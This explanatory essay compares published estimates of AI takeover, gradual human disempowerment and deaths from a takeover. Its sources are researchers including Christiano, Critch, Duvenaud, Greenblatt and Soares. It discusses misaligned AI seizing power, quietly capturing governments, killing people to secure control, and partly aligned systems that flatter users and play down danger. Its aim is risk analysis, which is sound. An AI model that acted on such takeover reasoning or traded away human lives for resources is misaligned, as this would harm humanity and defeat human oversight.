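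Christiano's estimates take into account efforts to prevent a catastrophe. He would raise the probability that human-built AI systems take over from 15% to about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. If nobody ever tried, and nothing else went wrong first, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. He gave these numbers reluctantly, because companies have commercial reasons to make their products behave and it is hard to say what "no effort" would mean.

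Christiano was answering a reader who thought a bad outcome was at least 95% likely without radical changes in society, because building very capable AI seems easier than aligning it. He replied that he had very little idea how serious the takeover problem would turn out to be. For instance, he was unsure whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly. He had little sympathy for people who were confident that the problem was real and hard to fix, or for people who were confident that it wasn't. But he conceded that someone in the first group might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would bring the total to 44%.

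### Two other readers' estimates

A commenter arrived at almost the same probability of takeover by a different method, using a deliberately simple set of numbers. They first set aside a 33% chance that events wouldn't fit any of their categories, and called it "Knightian uncertainty", an economists' term for uncertainty that people can't reliably express as a probability. Within the remaining 67%, they gave a 10% chance that misuse of AI causes an existential catastrophe. If it doesn't, they gave a 40% chance that AI becomes able to take over the world before anyone solves alignment, and a 60% chance that the solution comes first.

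The commenter didn't write out the multiplication, but these assumptions reproduce the published totals:

- Takeover: 67% × 90% × 40% = 24%
- Catastrophic misuse: 67% × 10% = 7%
- A good outcome: 67% × 90% × 60% = 36%

Takeover and misuse add up to 31%. The commenter expected many humans to live reasonably good lives in about half of the takeovers, and so lowered their estimate of the chance that everyone dies to about 15–20%.

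The difference between the commenter's 24% and Christiano's 22% is too small to mean anything. The commenter suspected that the similarity mostly showed how little information such numbers contain. Christiano and the commenter disagree more about catastrophes without a takeover, to which Christiano gives 24 percentage points (9 + 15) and the commenter gives 7. The commenter thinks the world is very robust and that derailing it would take active effort.

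Christiano replied that the world seems fairly robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, because for those "there is no outer feedback loop keeping things on the rails". Survivors of a plague or a war have an obvious reason to change course, but a society that has adopted disastrous values may see no problem to correct. The commenter agreed with this summary, so the two may be closer than the figures of 24 and 7 suggest. Some of the futures in Christiano's 15-point remainder could easily belong in the commenter's unassigned 33%.

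A second commenter put the probability of a ruined future much higher, at 80–90%. This person had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised to find their estimates closer together. The comment gave no breakdown or reasons, so it's unclear whether they disagreed about takeover, war or the other causes.

The same commenter asked what to call the 46%, given that Christiano would not attribute most of it to AI. "AI risk" doesn't fit very well, since only 22 of the 46 points involve AI systems taking control. One suggestion in the discussion was existential risk driven by explosive technological growth. The name matters for comparisons with other forecasters, who would compare their own estimates with the 22% if they count only what AI systems do, or with the 46% if they count everything that goes wrong during the transition.

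### Since 2023

Christiano does not appear to have published a revised set of these estimates. He became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and returned to the Alignment Research Center as its executive director in August 2026. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This newer figure doesn't replace his 22% estimate for takeover, because it covers only what AI systems may soon be able to do. The 22% also depends on whether such systems would try to take over and whether anybody could stop them.

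A public list of p(doom) estimates still gives Christiano's as 50%, dated May 2023. The accompanying note explains that this is roughly his probability of an irreversibly ruined future, but also gives his probability of human extinction as about 20%. His 20% was for the death of most humans, so his probability of extinction must be the same or lower.

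## Critch, Duvenaud and Greenblatt on gradual loss of control

Christiano's estimates separate takeover from mass death, but they don't show how much of his total comes from slow erosion. Andrew Critch (2024), an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the slow route separately in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He thought there was about an 85% chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI. He divided this into a 35% chance of extinction after people lose control of an early AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) and a further 50% chance of extinction through a gradual process he calls industrial dehumanization.

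Estimates this explicit are rare. David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, has published an estimate of the total risk but has not divided it between slow loss of influence and sudden takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks slow loss of influence adds little to the risk of a takeover.

### Critch's two routes to extinction

Critch dates both routes mainly by when extinction becomes inevitable, which could be years before anyone dies of it.

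| | Early loss of control | Industrial dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 35% | 50% |
| When extinction probably becomes inevitable | Before 2030 (28%) | 2030 to 2040 (40%) |
| When the last humans die in those cases | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2050 |
| Probability outside that period | 7% | 10% |

These dates follow from his expectation that AGI will arrive soon. In October 2024 he gave a 20% chance that developers would build it in 2025 and an 80% chance that they would by the end of 2029. A quotation in the comments gives 44% instead of the table's 40%, probably from an earlier version with an arithmetic mistake, since 80% of 50% is 40%.

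The post gives no dates for the remaining 17 percentage points. But in the comments, Critch put the chance that everyone will be dead by 2050 at about 85%, so he must expect everyone to die by then in nearly all of those cases too.

The two probabilities don't overlap. If an AI system escapes human control and then kills everyone by building an economy that has no place for them, he counts it under the 35%. The 50% covers only futures in which people keep control of the early systems, and those have a total probability of 65%. His estimates therefore imply a 50/65, or 77%, chance of slow extinction if people keep that control, so quoting the 50% as the remaining risk understates his pessimism.

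His slow route kills everyone, just as his fast one does, so his full 85% counts as extinction risk. A reader who assumed that people survive a gradual loss of control would wrongly subtract 50 points. The 85% may be too low for a count that also includes futures where humanity survives but loses its potential. He gives humanity a 15% chance of surviving, but doesn't say how much of that 15% leaves people in control of their future.

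Industrial dehumanization would take perhaps ten or twenty years, which is much longer than a sudden takeover but shorter than the slow erosion described in many accounts.

### An economy without people

Industrial dehumanization begins after developers have built AGI and learned to make it do what they ask. Companies use it to automate one industry after another. At first these industries still sell to people, but they also sell to each other. An automated mine might supply a robot factory, which supplies a power company, which supplies the mine. Eventually the automated industries can provide everything they need to keep running and growing, without people as workers or customers. Critch calls this the machine economy.

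The human economy consists of industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. It shrinks as investment and resources move to the machine economy. This could be fatal even if no AI system attacks anyone. Pollution or resource depletion could make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, or people could die in an armed conflict.

Most people would presumably object long before that, but Critch thinks it will happen anyway because a minority will accept it. He expects 1–10% of humans to willingly go along with the dehumanization of the economy and gain power as it proceeds, until they die and AI systems replace them too. He calls their attitude *successionism*, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity within our lifetimes. People could adopt it for different reasons and still work together, without revealing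 those reasons to each other or anyone else.

Critch doesn't think obedient AI would solve the problem, because successionists could own it. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants doesn't protect humanity if the owner doesn't mind human extinction.

Critch's evidence for successionism comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. This is worrying if true, but it's weak support for a 50% probability. AI developers aren't typical of humanity, and people who say in conversation that humanity deserves to be replaced won't necessarily help replace it. The minority would also have to gain power faster than everyone else for a decade or more without the majority stopping them.

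One commenter argued similarly that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the harder problem would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on how to prevent it. AI could help with both, and a gradual process would leave years to use it. This seems like the best objection to Critch's number. He would presumably answer that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, but he doesn't show that competitive pressure would be strong enough to overcome nearly everyone's wish to stay alive.

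Another commenter doubted that the slow route would have time to finish, because if technology is advanced enough to run an economy without people, somebody could probably also use it to kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident. Critch agreed that any extinction completed within the next decade would probably involve a loss of control. He pointed out that his forecast runs to 2050, but he didn't explain why a faster catastrophe wouldn't come first in the later years too.

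As a remedy, Critch proposes keeping the human economy strong. A company that makes its money from patients has a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive, so he wants industries like healthcare to gain enough from AI to keep pace with the machine economy. He started a healthcare business partly for this reason. When a reader asked how people could protect these industries without any economic, political or military power, he replied that they couldn't, and that humans must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. He put the chance of success at about 15%.

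### Duvenaud's 70 to 80%

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, put his probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80% in an interview recorded in August 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. The host, Rob Wiblin, had asked him to divide his probability between acute and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud defined what he meant by doom but did not give the split.

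This total doesn't separate gradual disempowerment from sudden loss of control. The interview was about gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud has also worked on sudden loss of control at the AI company Anthropic, and said he was still very worried about it. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't provide the split either, since it gives no probability for any outcome.

The future he considers most likely combines both routes. People gradually lose touch with the institutions that govern them, and perhaps much of the military becomes automated. Then something faster happens, such as a coup, a failure to align AI, or a takeover by an unexpected new kind of government. He and his co-authors wanted to show that people could lose control even without that last step, though he thinks this is less likely. If he did split his 70–80% between the two routes, the result might depend largely on where he counted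 this mixed case.

Duvenaud defines doom as a world in 2100 where almost everything he values has been destroyed. He added that "maybe we're not literally dead". In his example, people have been forced to become uploads, or computer copies of their minds, and the copies are poor and nobody ever runs them. Anyone counting only extinction would have to decide whether a stored copy of a person is a surviving human, and most people would probably say it isn't.

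Duvenaud gives no probability that people survive. In his account, life might at first be very good for the average person, with cheap goods and a luxury apartment. After the machine economy has doubled enough times, land or energy becomes scarce again. Other members of society start to resent a few people who use an acre of land to support their own small brains, when the same resources could run millions of more sympathetic digital beings. Even a property tax could then force people out. He finds it plausible that humans would instead keep a small income forever, and admits he has no conclusive argument against this. Still, he expects that by default something more competitive will replace humanity.

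Wiblin then asked how much lower the figure would be if Duvenaud approved of a dynamic future full of intelligent beings whose activities he doesn't currently find beautiful. Duvenaud said 5–10%, which is his probability that a single stable power takes control and gets its values mostly wrong. His two answers differ by at least 60 percentage points, though he expects the same events in both. He counts a future in which he, his family and most of humanity die as something close to doom, even if the beings that replace them have wonderful lives. Someone content with those successors could share all his predictions and report a probability of doom below 10%.

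Duvenaud's figure of 70–80% rests mainly on his expectation that competition will win in the long run. He argued that past empires always failed when they tried to fix their values, and that every species so far has had to change into something unrecognizable or die out. Wiblin had the opposite intuition, that one group would take over or the great powers would agree to divide the resources of space because they could see that fighting would destroy them. Duvenaud called this an open question that he had only just begun to think about and said that nobody should take his answer very seriously, which leaves little support for such a high figure.

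He also blamed part of his pessimism on governments, which he expects to use dangers such as bioweapons to justify excessive control over AI. His estimate would fall substantially if everyone could be given an AI system that served them fully but refused to help with terrorism.

### If AI does what its owners want

Greenblatt puts the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. In an online discussion after Duvenaud's interview, he wrote that if no such takeover happens, he doesn't currently expect humans to lose power to AI systems, except to successors they choose themselves. He agreed that such a loss was possible and gave no probability for it, but didn't think it probable enough to substantially change what he says in public. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also attributes to Greenblatt the view that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not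 an existential threat by itself.

His argument depends on self-interest and doesn't require anyone to cooperate. People with power generally want to keep it. If their AI systems really do what they want, they can ask the systems how to keep that power or have the systems pursue it for them. Shareholders won't vote for an arrangement that they know will leave them with nothing. AI systems can make every decision in a company, as long as humans still decide how to spend the profits.

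A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied with a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI systems compete for a week. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same but requires that its humans stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender predicted that team A would win, but that its humans would no longer be in charge.

Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive. He also thought the condition would put team B at almost no disadvantage. Its AI can seek power in the same way as team A's and leave the humans to decide what to do with the resources it gains. It must keep the humans alive, but feeding everyone on Earth costs only around 1% of world output today, and would cost an even smaller share of a much larger economy.

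He accepted that the result would be different if nobody had solved alignment. Suppose team B starts somewhere between three months behind team A and three months ahead, with every position equally likely. It needs to spend one month making its AI safe, so it wins only if it starts more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the safety work succeeds half the time, the chance that team B wins with its humans in charge is:

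2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Without the delay and the risk of failure, the chance would be 1/2, so careful people are a third as likely to win as they would otherwise be. But Greenblatt doesn't consider this gradual disempowerment. He blames it on team B's failure to align its AI and on the people in team A, who didn't care about keeping control. He also assumes the month's delay happens only once. His opponent expects companies to face the same choice between safety and speed repeatedly, even after AI systems have become fairly well aligned, and expects the people who take more risks to win each time.

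Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, defended a similar position in more detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that people will stop earning wages but some will still own companies and other assets. If AI systems can't earn wages, all income goes to these owners. If AI systems can earn wages, those wages may fall to little more than the cost of running them, because it's easy to make more computers, and governments could tax whatever is left. Humans would also remain the main customers for films, books and ideas, which would limit how hostile to humans culture could become.

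Davidson finds it particularly hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power. There are only a few dozen of them, and if alignment were solved, they would have honest, superintelligent advisers to warn them. He thinks they could probably reach an agreement in time.

Duvenaud gives historical examples of powerful people who failed to keep their position. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the wealth it created went to others. Kings with absolute power became figureheads. He also points out that the founders of several AI companies were convinced that AI could destroy humanity, and responded by starting rival companies instead of cooperating.

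The last example is the strongest. Aristocrats lost ground to merchants and factory owners who were working for themselves, but an AI system that truly serves its owner isn't trying to get rich at the owner's expense. The analogy works much better for AI systems that are only partly aligned. Davidson reached the same conclusion when he tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies selling systems that don't seek power but don't fully serve their users either. The systems flatter people and play down the danger, and people come to think it's fine for AI to use a growing share of the world's resources for its own purposes. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubted that AI would stay half-aligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed.

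### Which humans stay in charge

Greenblatt and Davidson argue only that *some* humans would keep power. Greenblatt accepted that everyone might quickly lose their jobs, and said his argument shouldn't reassure the typical person. Another participant in the discussion thought control might end up with one to three people.

Davidson considers extreme concentration of power a serious danger and agrees that the economic process in *Gradual Disempowerment* could cause it without anybody plotting a coup. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those two dangers had a combined probability of 40%, for example, this ratio would imply about 4% for the disempowerment of all humans.

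It may matter little to most people whether they lose power to an AI system or to a human ruler. Duvenaud said he would be very scared of a human dictator who didn't need human citizens. Even the worst governments in history killed only some fraction of their people, mainly, he thinks, because they needed the rest. Obedient AI would remove that need, so it would protect its owners much better than it would protect anyone else.

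Greenblatt's argument therefore supports a low probability that humans lose everything to AI if no misaligned takeover happens. It doesn't support a low probability that most people lose their influence, or that the few who keep theirs create a permanent dystopia, which would count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. It also doesn't address Critch's worry about owners who want AI to replace humanity. Greenblatt explicitly excludes successors that humans appoint, but he doesn't say whether a small minority could appoint them for everyone else.

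### The 2.6% estimate

Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed can give a far lower number. For example, a blogger with the pen name Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers all of humanity. He multiplied the probabilities of five steps, estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier steps had gone badly. The estimate is from his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

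| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligent AI that acts on goals | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves it catastrophically misaligned | 30% |
| More advanced alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| No near-miss persuades people to shut it down | 40% |
| It is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |
| All five | 2.6% |

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. He notes that the total would be 59% if each step had a 90% probability, and still about one in three at 80% each.

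He also gave about an 8% probability that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way in the near future. If the two figures don't overlap, his total is 10.6%, and misaligned AI accounts for a quarter of it. He doesn't divide the 8% between extinction and disempowerment, or between slow and sudden routes. His wording suggests deliberate misuse more than a slow loss of human influence, so the 8% isn't an estimate of gradual disempowerment.

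Bentham's Bulldog's five steps mostly leave out slow erosion of human influence. In 82% of his possible futures, somebody builds superintelligent AI and it is aligned (90% × 91%). His calculation treats all of these as safe from misalignment, which is reasonable. But Duvenaud's argument is about these futures, where AI does what people ask and they lose control anyway. Success at alignment lowers the 2.6% but isn't evidence about the risk Duvenaud describes. Bentham's Bulldog does think that most of the value humanity stands to lose will be lost in futures that are merely much worse than they could have been, but neither of his figures includes those.

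### Slow losses that end in a takeover

Forecasters also disagree about what to call a future that contains both slow erosion and a takeover. Greenblatt defines "takeover" broadly. The AI systems must gain their resources in a way that people would reasonably consider mostly illegitimate, but this doesn't have to be quick or violent, and many humans may survive. A carefully planned capture of governments counts if citizens or leaders would strongly object once they understood it. He doesn't count cases where misaligned AI systems become rich through legal trade, perhaps by forming a cartel to keep their wages high.

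Critch divides futures by cause and includes only those that end in extinction. The same events can therefore fall under different headings:

| What happens | Critch | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| An early AGI escapes control, and its industries slowly kill everyone | Early loss of control | Misaligned takeover |
| AI systems quietly capture governments, and people survive | Survival | Misaligned takeover |
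| AI systems gain nearly all wealth through legal trade, and people survive | Survival | Disempowerment without a takeover |
| A few people rule everyone else through obedient AI | Survival | Humans still in power |

Under Duvenaud's definition, any of these futures could count as doom if it destroyed almost everything he values, regardless of how that happened.

Even Critch's scheme has no clear place for a future in which people hand over most industries to AI during the 2030s, and a later AI system then seizes what is left and kills them. In his post, the 35% covers only the first few AGI systems, but in the comments he counts any extinction from a loss-of-control event there. If he applied the second rule strictly, some of his 50% might move into the 35% category, but his total would stay at 85%.

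Greenblatt's low estimate of the risk from gradual disempowerment partly reflects these choices. His 40% already includes some quiet, gradual losses of control. Someone who classed those losses as gradual disempowerment could agree with him about how likely each future is and still report a much higher risk from gradual disempowerment.

Estimates depend just as much on what counts as keeping control. The commenter who questioned Greenblatt about his 40% put extinction at 15–30% and thought that perhaps 90% of the remaining futures would involve permanent disempowerment. That implies a 63–77% chance that people survive without control, and at least a 91% chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment. But this commenter would call people disempowered unless individual humans eventually had at least the resources of a star. By that standard, everyone on Earth could live in comfort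 for thousands of years and still be disempowered. Another participant had a much lower standard and wouldn't consider it a tragedy if humans flourished in 10% of the galaxy while AI systems used the rest for their own purposes.

Nobody appears to have published a newer split in 2026 that separates slow erosion from takeover. Duvenaud said in his interview that some of his co-authors, including the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, were working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They wanted to turn the theory into specific questions that experts and superforecasters could answer with probabilities.

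Such questions are difficult to write. The share of national income that goes to humans may be a misleading measure, because Duvenaud expects hybrids of humans and AI to claim that they are human too. A high share might only mean that this claim had been accepted. Better decisions made with the help of AI could show either that people have more control over their lives or that they have begun to hand it over.

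## How many people would die in an AI takeover

Someone who expects AI systems to take over may not expect them to kill everyone. If takeovers often leave survivors, counting only extinction leaves out part of the sudden risk as well as part of the slow risk. Christiano's estimates implied at least a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people (11 of 22 percentage points). Greenblatt later considered each cause of death separately in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If misaligned AI systems take over, he expects about 50% of the people now alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at 25%.

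The 50% is an average over possible futures, not a prediction that half of humanity will die. In a quarter of those futures everyone dies, and in the other three quarters he expects about 35% of people to die on average:

25% × 100% + 75% × 35% = 51%

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He doesn't think moderate disagreements about the numbers should change what anyone does, because even a takeover with many survivors would leave humans powerless and probably make the future much worse. The numbers matter more to people who don't count disempowerment as doom, because they would leave every takeover that people survive out of their estimates of doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of online polls, found that about 80% of the 21 people who answered a question about the definition held this view, though they were a tiny, self-selected group.

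### Takeover, death and extinction

Greenblatt uses "takeover" in much the same broad sense as in his 40% estimate, so the 25% also covers some slow captures of power. To count as a takeover, misaligned AI systems must seize effectively all the power of civilizations that began on Earth, without some other group of humans controlling the AI systems. He excludes futures in which digital copies of human minds hold a significant share of the power.

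His definition of death is unusually broad. If an AI rewired people's brains without their consent so that they approved of everything it did, he would count them as dead. He would also count people as dead if it copied their minds into a computer and they would still object after thinking it over. People who accept becoming digital copies count as survivors.

Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead, in this sense, within 300 years. Greenblatt doesn't count cases where humanity makes an informed choice to end its existence or become something very inhuman. He imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years, but thought full extinction could take considerably longer. A forecast that stops at 2100 could therefore exclude some of his 25%, and Christiano's ten-year limit could exclude much of it.

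These definitions don't quite match an extinction-only count. Greenblatt would count humanity as extinct if people were still alive but had rewired brains, but not if they survived only as willing copies on a computer. He doesn't think the treatment of copies makes much difference to his numbers.

### How the 25% adds up

Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover could kill people. AI-run industry could grow until it boils the oceans or takes the living world apart for energy and materials. The AI systems could actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Or they could kill people to gain and keep power.

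| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About a 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the extinction cases |
| An active motive to kill | 4% | About an 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, under the same condition |

Simply adding the chances of extinction gives 24%. The total is closer to 23%, because the 5% applies only to the 85% of futures in which expansion doesn't kill everyone, so it contributes about 4 points. Greenblatt rounds to 25%, and the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about any of the individual estimates.

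The figure for industrial expansion starts with an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, so people survive the expansion in about 70% of cases (85% × 80% = 68%). There is also perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which lowers the 20% to about 15%:

85% × 85% = 72%

Some AI systems might not aim to expand quickly, which improves humanity's odds a little more. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from there to a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The 15% happens to equal the chance that the AI systems have no motive to spare people, in which case he expects everyone to die.

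AI systems could develop an active motive to kill people through training. They learn from vast amounts of material about humans, which might leave them with strange preferences about what humans should be like. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because on reflection the systems would probably care about something less specific than the condition of the people alive at the time.

Greenblatt finds it hard to say how many people the takeover itself would kill. A weaker AI has more reason to kill, because it can't be sure of winning while humans can launch missiles or build a rival. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI might need human allies for a while, and he was moderately persuaded by the observation that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population.

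Several readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought its comparison with coups was weak. People who stage a coup want a population to rule and may fear foreign sanctions, but an AI taking over the world would have neither reason to limit killing. Greenblatt replied that killing many people early could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that builds up control gradually may have nothing to gain from killing them by the end. That seems right for a patient AI with no competitors, but a risky and violent plan becomes more attractive if several AI systems are each trying to take over first.

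One of these readers suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war and rebuild with whatever robots and factories remained. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. The reader accepted that his information about nuclear winter was out of date.

### What it costs to spare people

The argument that some people would survive a takeover depends on how little the AI would lose by keeping them alive. An AI in full control of the Earth could eventually spread to a huge number of galaxies, but the longer it waits, the more of them move permanently out of reach. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. With a delay that short, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever have.

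Most of the delay would come from moving people to safety. The AI could build industry at full speed until it had the capacity to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. Leaving the Earth habitable and building mainly in space would take longer, though he thinks probably still less than a year. An AI with a weak motive to keep people alive might choose the shelters, so some survivors in his estimate could be living in them on a planet without oceans.

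Christiano had made a similar argument in 2023. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought people would spend much more than that on many minor goals, such as treating fictional characters well. If AI systems had preferences as varied as ours, some small part of them might favour leaving humans alive.

An AI's motive for keeping humans alive could come from its own preferences or from trade. The AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. Greenblatt thinks trade is the more important source, perhaps 60% of the case for a motive, though he isn't sure.

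Even an AI with a small motive could let people die, for any of three reasons:

- It is impatient, so a month's delay matters far more to it than the loss of a few distant galaxies.
- It is racing other AI systems and can't reach an agreement with them. A short delay costs AI systems as a group almost nothing, but it could cost one competitor a large part of its share.
- It makes a mistake or never gets around to saving people, much as human organizations usually neglect their tiniest priorities.

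Greenblatt's 20% covers all of these. Christiano considered conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

A small motive to save humanity also gives little protection against the other causes of death. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to save humanity probably wouldn't accept a noticeably greater risk of losing a war to do so.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

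A commenter on Redwood's blog accepted most of this reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%. The commenter attributed most of that chance to trade with aliens, now or later, and gave only about 1% to preferences the AI picks up in training. The commenter argued that if developers could make an AI care about real people in a lasting way, they would probably have done well enough to prevent the takeover, and that a partial success would more likely produce an AI that fills computers with crude simulated humans who praise its work.

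This disagreement greatly affects the estimate. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with full power and no motive to spare people would eventually kill them all. If he replaced his 85% with 10–15% and kept everything else, his estimated chance of extinction given a takeover would rise from 25% to roughly 85–90%. No measurements exist to settle which figure is closer to the truth.

Other readers thought he was wrong to measure the resources an AI would give up to spare humans as a fraction of the total. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could slightly prefer that humans survive and still choose the extra galaxy, with its roughly hundred billion stars. Another reader estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could do as much computing in one second as all of today's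 computers could in 3 billion years.

Greenblatt answered that he meant caring enough to give up a tiny fraction of its wealth, however rich the AI becomes. Few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, and he doubts that humans who found a planet of aliens wanting to be left alone would kill them for their raw materials. He conceded that an AI that cares only about how the matter in the universe ends up arranged would have no reason to leave humans in place. His critics thought he was generalizing from a single example, since evolution shaped human kindness and training shapes AI systems very differently. His argument seems weakest on this point, because sparing people would use so little of an AI's resources that a small motive could be enough, but that isn't evidence that the motive will exist.

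Another difficulty with trade is that the buyers might not want what humans want. Some aliens might prefer frozen brain scans to a living population, or they might prefer a zoo they could adjust to their taste. Stored scans would also be easier to sell to many buyers. Greenblatt thought it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would consider as bad as death.

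He became a little less optimistic during this discussion. He put the chance that an AI would care enough on its own account at about 35%, though in another comment he had put it at roughly 50%. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of effective extinction at about 25%. It isn't clear whether the 25% covers all causes or only expansion. If it covers all causes, his original estimate hasn't changed, but if it replaces the 15% for expansion, the total rises to about a third.

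### "Everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect no survivors. Shortly before the book came out, Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the mostly helpful behaviour of today's AI systems doesn't reassure him. He argued that an AI may do nearly what its developers want during training, but that a small difference at that stage can become very large once the AI is more capable. If so, the traces of kindness in current systems are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would treat people.

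Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for humanity would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth, and Greenblatt agrees. They disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent, which Soares's post wasn't meant to settle.

In the discussion that followed, Soares's position was less absolute than the book's title. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. But he expected it to create an improved imitation of humans, much as people trying to preserve nature might redesign it to remove animal suffering, and he didn't count the imitation as human survival. He also found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity in an alien zoo.

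Part of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Greenblatt would count people as survivors if the AI revived them as digital copies and they were content with that, while Soares would probably say they had died. Another participant complained that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and that a claim of near-certain death therefore needs its own evidence. That demand is reasonable, because an argument that humanity will lose control of the future doesn't establish that everyone will die.

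### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin predicted much more extreme outcomes. He gave a 29% chance that humans die out or that only a tiny fraction remain in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligent AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these don't assume a takeover.

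Levin calculated that they imply about 89% expected fatalities given a takeover, but he didn't show his working. The figure comes out right if takeovers account for the entire 29% and 8%, and if the 8% involves the death of half of humanity on average:

(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) / 37 = 89%

On this reading, a takeover always kills at least 1% of people, which is a strong assumption because a bloodless takeover is one of the main possibilities in dispute. If 10 of the 63 points were takeovers with hardly any deaths, expected fatalities given a takeover would fall from 89% to 33/47, or 70%. The probability of extinction given a takeover is at most 29/37, or 78%, on the same reading, and it would be lower if some of the 29% involves survivors in zoos.

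Levin's main argument is that people who saw that the oceans were going to boil would resist desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. He also thinks that armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and that deaths then rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

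These are good reasons to doubt that an AI would kill about half of humanity and leave the rest alone. They are less useful for judging whether it would kill nearly everyone or almost no one. An AI that had already secured complete control could move people into shelters before it damaged the planet, and resistance would make little difference by then. Levin's last argument challenges Greenblatt more. He says that when today's AI systems defy people, they often seem to be hallucinating or acting out a malicious persona, so a future AI might not calculate what it would lose by letting humans live. Greenblatt allows for irrational AI systems, but only as one of three problems to which he assigns a combined 20%.

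### Applying the 25% to other forecasts

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt about how many people it would kill, and said takeover was the main reason he expected massive numbers of deaths in the coming decade. Multiplying his 35% by the 25% chance of extinction after a takeover gives the chance that a takeover within ten years eventually leads to extinction. The chance that humans die out within ten years is lower, because extinction could come centuries after the takeover.

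Greenblatt's 25% is harder to apply to a general p(doom), such as the 12% that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave in August 2025. A p(doom) can include disasters without any takeover, such as a war fought with AI weapons. It can also already exclude takeovers that people survive, in which case multiplying by 25% would count survival twice.

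## The Forecasting Research Institute's collapse-based question

A survey can avoid some of this ambiguity by specifying in advance which outcomes count. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in two projects in 2022 and 2023, defining catastrophes by things one could in principle measure, such as the number of people alive. That made the answers easier to interpret, but it left out futures in which people survive without any control.

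### The 2022 persuasion tournament

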